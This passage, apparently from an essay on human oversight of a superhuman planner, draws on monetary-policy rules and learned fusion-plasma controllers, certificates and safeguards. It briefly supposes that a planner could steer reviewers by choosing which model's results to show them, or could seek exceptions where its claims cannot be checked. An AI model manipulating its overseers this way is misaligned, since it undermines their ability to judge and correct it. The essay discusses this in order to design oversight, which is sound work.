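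Even compliance with a rule depends on an estimate of the output gap, because nobody can observe the economy's trend. If one estimate puts output 1% above trend and another puts it 1% below, the Taylor rule prescribes a rate of 6% under the first and 5% under the second. A version that responds twice as strongly to output prescribes 6.5% and 4.5%.

*Evaluating Rules in the Fed's Report and Measuring Discretion*, by Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland, reports a larger discrepancy in applying rules that the Fed publishes. One of them keeps interest rates low until the price level has caught up with a path that rises 2% a year. In the Fed's calculation, this rule would have kept the rate near zero for about nine years after the financial crisis. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland used a different measure of inflation and different estimates of the economy's trend, and in their calculation the rate reached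 zero for a single quarter. They could not trace the whole difference because the Fed did not publish all its inputs. Reviewers can avoid this problem by naming in advance a source for each input, one that the planner does not control.

Another rule on the Fed's list is too easy to follow because it sets each quarter's interest rate by adjusting the previous quarter's actual rate. If the Fed departs from the rule by a full percentage point, the next prescription starts from the new rate and so includes the departure. Cochrane and colleagues compare this to a diet that allows no more doughnuts than yesterday. They found that actual rates have stayed close to this rule since 1960, but that the gaps were much larger when they calculated each prescription from the rule's previous prescription instead of the actual rate.

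Checking the second, merit, requires running models, and most reviewers have to take the results on trust. Cochrane and colleagues tested four rules in seven models. The rule that starts from last quarter's rate did very well in the forward-looking models but made a backward-looking one unstable. The Taylor rule kept both kinds of model stable. In a backward-looking model, raising the rate by more than inflation rises stops inflation from running away. In a forward-looking one, it rules out the self-fulfilling paths described above.

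The models used to test the rules are in a public database, so a legislature could hire someone to rerun the tests. A rerun would find mistakes in the calculations, but it could not show whether any of the models describes the real economy. The models also have a good deal in common, because economists estimated most of them from the same few decades of American data. The researchers who ran the tests have a stake in the results, since Taylor helped evaluate his own rule and Wieland and Williams wrote some of the models.

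The best rule also depends on the model. Cochrane and colleagues describe a comparison of 100 versions of the Taylor rule in two well-known models. In one, the best version responded strongly to inflation and weakly to the output gap. In the other, which the Fed uses, the best version did the reverse. A reviewer who sees results from only one model could misjudge which rule is best, and a planner that chose which model to show her could steer her towards the rule it preferred.

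A planner that uses machine learning could search for rules with thousands of adjustable numbers instead of three. The results for eight and twelve numbers suggest that much of the extra detail would fit the peculiarities of the training model. A rule trained on historical data would also be open to the Lucas critique. Reviewers could ask for the rule's results in models not used in training. Levin and Williams tested their compromise rules this way in five further models. When output counted in the loss, losses were between 3% and 68% above the minimum, so the rules remained acceptable but did noticeably worse than in the three models used to design them.

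### When nobody listed the conditions

A central bank can hardly push interest rates below zero, because people would hold cash instead, but the Taylor rule has no such limit. According to Cochrane and colleagues, the rule gave a negative rate from the second quarter of 2009 to the first quarter of 2010. A bank could not have followed the rule during that period, and the rule had no fallback. The Fed's list now includes versions that make up for such a period by keeping rates low for longer afterwards.

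Central bankers defend discretion, the freedom to depart from a rule, by arguing that it lets them respond to events the rule leaves out. In any given model this is correct, because the optimal policy responds to every variable and every shock. It is harder to show that actual departures have helped. Cochrane and colleagues report a study of three versions of the Taylor rule, which found that the average loss was 1.7 to 3.2 times as high in periods when the Fed departed from the rule as in periods when it stayed close. But the departures may not have caused the higher losses, since an oil shock can damage the economy and push the bank away from its rule at the same time. As a better test, they propose removing the bank's past departures from a model, keeping all the other shocks, and seeing whether inflation and output would have been steadier.

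A law can also allow departures from a rule but require an explanation. The Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act, a 2015 American bill that never became law, would have made the Fed set a rule and suspend it only if it publicly explained its reasons to Congress. The same arrangement for a superhuman planner would let reviewers leave routine decisions to the rule and spend their time on the exceptions.

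The planner would probably ask for exceptions where it knows something that reviewers cannot easily check. Reviewers can still limit the size of each exception and require it to expire after a few months unless they renew it. They can also ask the planner to forecast what will happen with and without the exception, though they will be able to check only one forecast against events.

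## Fusion plasma: control too fast for a person to follow

A central bank's committee can debate an interest-rate decision for days, but a tokamak needs control too fast for people to debate. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles hotter than the core of the sun. Nuclei in the plasma fuse and release energy, which may one day generate electricity. A tall, narrow plasma keeps its heat better than a round one, but it is unstable. If it drifts slightly up or down, the drift grows within milliseconds until the plasma hits the wall. Tokamaks use rapid feedback rather than long forecasts to prevent this.

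### Pushing back in time

Let x be the distance the plasma has drifted from its proper position. Left alone, the drift grows at a rate a. If a controller measures x and pushes back with strength k, then

dx/dt = ax − kx = (a − k)x.

The drift dies out whenever k exceeds a. The controller needs no forecast, and it doesn't even need the exact value of a.

Real controllers act on slightly old measurements. If the reaction delay is t, the push at any moment depends on where the plasma was a time t earlier. The push can then be too strong, because the controller keeps pushing after the plasma has returned and throws it out the other side. At the greatest workable strength, the plasma swings back and forth without the swings growing or shrinking. If w is the angular frequency of the swings, the equation with the delay requires

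a = k cos(wt) and w = k sin(wt).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan(wt) = w/a. Between zero and a quarter-turn, the tangent of an angle is larger than the angle, so w/a must be larger than wt, which requires a × t to be below 1. If a × t is 1 or more, no strength k works. When a × t is 0.1, k can be anything from a to about 15a. The upper limit falls to about 2.5a when a × t is 0.5, and to 1.17a when it is 0.9.

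In a 2022 experiment described below, the drift grew at a rate of about 1,400 per second. At that rate, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre in the plasma's position reaches ten centimetres in about 8 milliseconds, and measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 1.6 milliseconds. The controller acted every 0.1 milliseconds, so a × t was about 0.14, although sensors and power supplies added some delay.

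A controller that stores its recent commands can calculate where the plasma is now and so handle longer delays. But this calculation is a short forecast that needs a good model, and any new disturbance still grows by a factor of exp(at) before the first correction arrives.

The condition on a × t means that a simple controller, whether a person or a machine, can handle a disturbance only if the disturbance takes longer than 0.69t to double. Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe PACMAN, a system that runs AI controllers on the largest American tokamak. Hale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, quotes Rothstein as saying that PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds, while a focused operator responds "on the order of seconds".

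| Who reacts | Delay | Shortest doubling time it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic controller in the 2022 experiment | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |
| PACMAN | 20 milliseconds | 14 milliseconds |
| Focused human operator | 1 second | 0.7 seconds |
| Committee that meets weekly | 7 days | 4.9 days |

The drift in the 2022 experiment doubled every 0.5 milliseconds, which is too fast for both PACMAN and a person. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that PACMAN is unsuitable for such events.

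The pinball section described the claim that fast control can replace prediction. If that is right, a limit on prediction does little to reduce a planner's advantage in speed. Neither the planner nor the reviewer can predict the plasma more than a few milliseconds ahead, but only the planner can act within that time. The reviewer cannot approve each push on the plasma, so she has to approve in advance the rule that chooses the pushes.

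### Controllers that learned in simulation

Engineers traditionally built magnetic control from several separate controllers, and each new plasma shape took a lot of new design work. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a single neural network that replaced these controllers on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to raise a score. The network's score rose as the plasma came closer to the shape, position and current that the researchers wanted, and fell sharply if the plasma crossed a limit.

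The program practised in a simulator, usually for one to three days, with 5,000 copies running in parallel. The researchers varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile from run to run without giving the program the values, so it had to learn a plan that worked across all the differences they had thought to include.

The finished network has about 266,000 parameters and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It worked on the real machine without further training. In one test lasting most of a second, it kept the plasma's boundary within about 0.75 cm of the target on average. In another, it held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 0.2 seconds.

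When the researchers asked only for a steady position and current, the program chose a rounder plasma on its own. That shape does not have the vertical instability. The choice is like the pinball player's decision to trap the ball. A reviewer can understand it from the shape alone, even though she could not follow the network's arithmetic.

The network is also harder to inspect than conventional systems, which calculate the plasma's shape during the experiment and use it to correct the coils. Degrave and colleagues' network converts magnetic measurements directly into voltages, and the researchers reconstructed the shape only afterwards. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the same approach to DIII-D, the American tokamak that PACMAN runs on. Skipping the reconstruction simplifies the system but removes an intermediate result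 that a person could have checked.

Other instabilities do require a short forecast. In a tearing instability, the nested magnetic surfaces that contain the plasma break. Tearing instabilities are the leading cause of disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses. Greenwald (2019), in *AI accelerates fusion energy research*, reported that AI could predict disruptions 30 milliseconds ahead, the warning time needed at ITER, a much larger tokamak under construction in France.

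In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a controller at DIII-D to act on such a forecast. The controller could change the power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma. A model built from past experiments predicted the plasma's pressure and its "tearability", the likelihood of tearing, 25 milliseconds after each action. If the predicted tearability T was below a threshold h, the score was the predicted pressure. Otherwise it was h − T, which is zero or negative. The controller therefore learned to raise the pressure as far as it could while keeping T below h.

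Under a conventional controller, a plasma tore at 2.6 seconds and collapsed at 3.1. The learned controllers with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 each kept a plasma going to the planned end of the run. The most cautious one, with a threshold of 0.2, kept the tearability very low for five seconds, but a large instability appeared at 5.5 seconds and the plasma did not last to the planned end. The model predicted the instability 300 milliseconds ahead, which Princeton Engineering (2024) compares to a slow blink. The controller responded by calling for less beam power, but the power was already at a minimum that the researchers had set to keep the plasma from losing its high-performance state. They had left this minimum out of the training.

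One run per threshold cannot show which threshold is best. But the failure shows how a limit meant to protect performance can stop a controller from making a correction it needs. Reviewers who add limits to a planner's controller should test the limits and the controller together.

Researchers have since extended learned control to more machines. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations of learned magnetic control on five tokamaks. The paper's own controller, so far tested only in simulation, handles the start of an experiment on the Chinese tokamak EAST, when the plasma has to grow and then detach from the wall. A conventional controller handles vertical stability, the fastest part of the control problem.

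A search for better controllers can produce one that people can read. *Praxist* (2026) reports a controller for a simulated tokamak similar to Britain's MAST-U. Like the controller engineers had used on the real machine, it makes corrections in proportion to each error and to how fast the error is changing. The older design combines the errors through a dense table of numbers. The new one replaces the table with a sparse pattern of plus and minus signs, which a person could read, although it tracks seven features of the plasma's geometry instead of four.

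### Proofs about a controller nobody can read

A reviewer who cannot follow a controller may still be able to check a proof about it. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state of a system. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and always falls as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system must settle at the target, much as a ball that always rolls downhill ends up at the lowest point. In the one-variable example without a delay, V = x² works because

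dV/dt = 2x × dx/dt = 2(a − k)x²,

which is negative whenever k exceeds a and x is not zero. Checking this takes one line of calculus, and the reviewer does not need to know how anyone found V.

A barrier function proves that a system never enters a forbidden region. Suppose the plasma must stay within 10 cm of its position, and disturbances can push it at up to 50 cm per second. The drift x may never settle at zero, so the Lyapunov proof no longer applies. Let B = 100 − x², which is positive inside the permitted zone and zero at its edge. At the edge, the controller pulls the plasma inwards at 10(k − a) cm per second. If k exceeds a by at least 5 per second, this pull at least matches the strongest disturbance, so B cannot fall below zero and the plasma cannot leave the zone.

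Like the computed exploitability of a poker program, these certificates cover every case in the model, not just the ones somebody tried. They are hard to find because no general method exists. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) train a neural network on sampled states of the system to serve as V. A checking program then looks for any state where V is not positive or does not fall. If it finds one, they add that state to the training data and repeat the process until the checker proves that none remain.

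Their networks consist of flat pieces, so the checker divides the possible states into regions where V is a flat surface. V's lowest point in each region is always at a corner, so testing the corners is enough to show that V is positive. Showing that V always falls takes a finer search, because the system's laws of motion are curved. In an example with two variables and eight neurons, the checker divided the states into 16 regions and found violations in ten, although the system does settle at its target. A certificate can therefore fail because of the choice of V, even if the controller is good.

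Checking a neural certificate can also be hard. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete. This means a single bad state quickly proves a certificate wrong, but no known method can quickly rule out every bad state in all cases. Their software does one step of the check, listing the regions, more than 150 times as fast as competing tools.

The number of variables is the main obstacle to checking. A grid with ten values per variable has 100 points for two variables and ten billion for ten. Modern checkers do much better than a grid, but checking can still become intractable as variables are added, according to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which tested its method on six simulated systems. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) states that exact checks are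 also difficult for deeper networks.

Researchers have found ways to reduce the work. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) designs the network so that V is automatically positive, which leaves only the condition that V falls to check. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) reuse certificates from one group of robots or vehicles for another with the same structure. A plasma does not divide into matching parts, and Adishchev and colleagues estimate that the state of their simulated plasma has hundreds of independent quantities.

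According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), a certificate establishes that a requirement holds on the model of the system, so even a complete proof applies only to the model. The proof with V = x² would approve any k above a, including 20a. But if the real machine has a delay t and a × t is 0.1, any k above about 15a makes the plasma swing more and more widely until it hits the wall. A reviewer could therefore check the algebra correctly and still approve a controller that fails.

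Some methods try to allow for this. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), Zhou and colleagues fit a model to measurements of an unknown system and then prove that the controller works. They include an allowance for errors in the model, but the reviewer still has to decide whether it is large enough, and she can learn that only from the real system.

### Optimal and fragile

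For some models, engineers can calculate the best feedback controller exactly. If the controller can measure the whole state of the system without error, the best design has a guaranteed safety margin. For example, it still works if its pushes are only a little more than half as strong as intended. In practice, controllers have to estimate the state from incomplete and noisy measurements. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that the best controllers then have no guaranteed margin.

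Doyle proved this with a counterexample that has just two variables. Let m be the actual strength of the controller's push divided by its intended strength. The system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + s).

Here q is how heavily the designer penalises deviations from the target relative to the effort of correcting them, and s is the intensity of the random disturbances relative to the noise in the measurements.

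| q and s | Extra push that makes the system unstable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

With q and s at 100, an amplifier that delivers 1% more than its specification makes the system unstable, even though the controller is optimal for its model. Designers had often raised q and s hoping to make their controllers less sensitive to errors, but in this example raising them reduces the error the system can tolerate. Doyle adds that similar examples are easy to construct for systems that are stable without control.

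Doyle's example has feedback at every moment but almost no robustness, so a plan that needs no long forecast can still be fragile. A planner that searches hard for the best result in its model may choose a similarly fragile plan, like the optimal interest-rate plan that became unstable in another model of the economy.

A reviewer who doesn't understand the controller can still look for this weakness by running it in a simulator with every command 20% stronger or weaker, or with extra delay. In the one-variable example with a × t at 0.5, a controller with k = 2.4a fails if its push is 6% too strong, while one with k = 1.6a still works if its push is 58% too strong or 37% too weak. Doyle concluded that engineers have to test the margins of each design, and that giving up some accuracy in estimating the state may make a controller more robust.

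### What operators rely on besides proofs

Degrave and colleagues left formal analysis of their controller's robustness to future work, and they warn that its training does not guarantee it will avoid disruptions. Operators of learned controllers rely instead on several layers of protection.

The first is simulation. Adishchev and colleagues ran their controller on 1,024 test scenarios spread evenly over the range of targets. It detached the plasma from the wall in 86% of them and kept it detached to the end in 58%. For targets of 300–350 kiloamperes, it kept the plasma detached to the end in only 28%, compared with about 74% at lower currents. Adishchev and colleagues also give a formula for detachment: the plasma will probably detach if its minor radius (roughly half its width) in centimetres is more than 0.204 times the current in kiloamperes, minus 37.8. At 300 kiloamperes, that means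 more than about 23.5 cm. A reviewer can use this rule to refuse targets without knowing how the network works, but the rule's accuracy depends on the simulator's.

Researchers also test controllers in stages, both in simulation and on the real machine. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Seo's team saw in simulation that their controller was changing its commands too rapidly, and smoothed the commands before the real run. At TCV, a conventional controller formed each plasma, then handed it over to the controller being tested at a set time. Before one experiment that heated the plasma, the researchers ran the same controller without heating to see how it behaved.

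PACMAN checks incoming measurements for errors and passes them to AI models, and controllers turn the models' outputs into commands. It then keeps every command within fixed limits, whatever the models recommend. Its tearing controller also applies a simple rule to a prediction that people can't interpret. When the predicted chance of tearing passes 10%, the first microwave heater turns towards the place where tearing would start, and when the chance passes 20%, the second does too. A reviewer can judge these thresholds and separately score the predictions against past experiments.

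If a controller is missing a measurement it needs, or if two controllers give conflicting commands, PACMAN issues no command. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing is sometimes more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest adding automatic sequences to shut the plasma down gently. A reviewer who is unsure about a business plan can usually refuse it or wait, but doing nothing in a tokamak can let the plasma collapse. The safe fallback therefore also needs a working controller.

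Degrave and colleagues recommend that machines that cannot tolerate disruptions have a simpler backup controller, or an interlock that steps in when the plasma crosses a limit. Engineers can test either one thoroughly because it has only one job. If the main controller fails in one experiment in 100 and the backup fails one time in 1,000, both fail in one experiment in 100,000, provided the failures are independent. If both systems rely on the same sensor, a single fault can disable both.

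These layers also have to keep up with new versions of the AI. According to Hale, the first model took months to build into PACMAN, but the second took a couple of days, and Rothstein expects that researchers could retrain and replace a model every week. Results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one, as with the weather models. Speed helps, because reviewers can automatically rerun a large set of simulated tests whenever the model changes.

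Tests on real machines are harder to repeat. Seo and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions could do irreversible damage inside ITER, so its operators cannot measure a controller's failure rate by counting the disruptions it causes. To show with 95% confidence that a controller causes a disruption in fewer than one experiment in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 experiments in a row with no disruptions. Most of the evidence will have to come from smaller tokamaks and simulators, and reviewers will have to judge how well it applies to a machine that nobody has run before.
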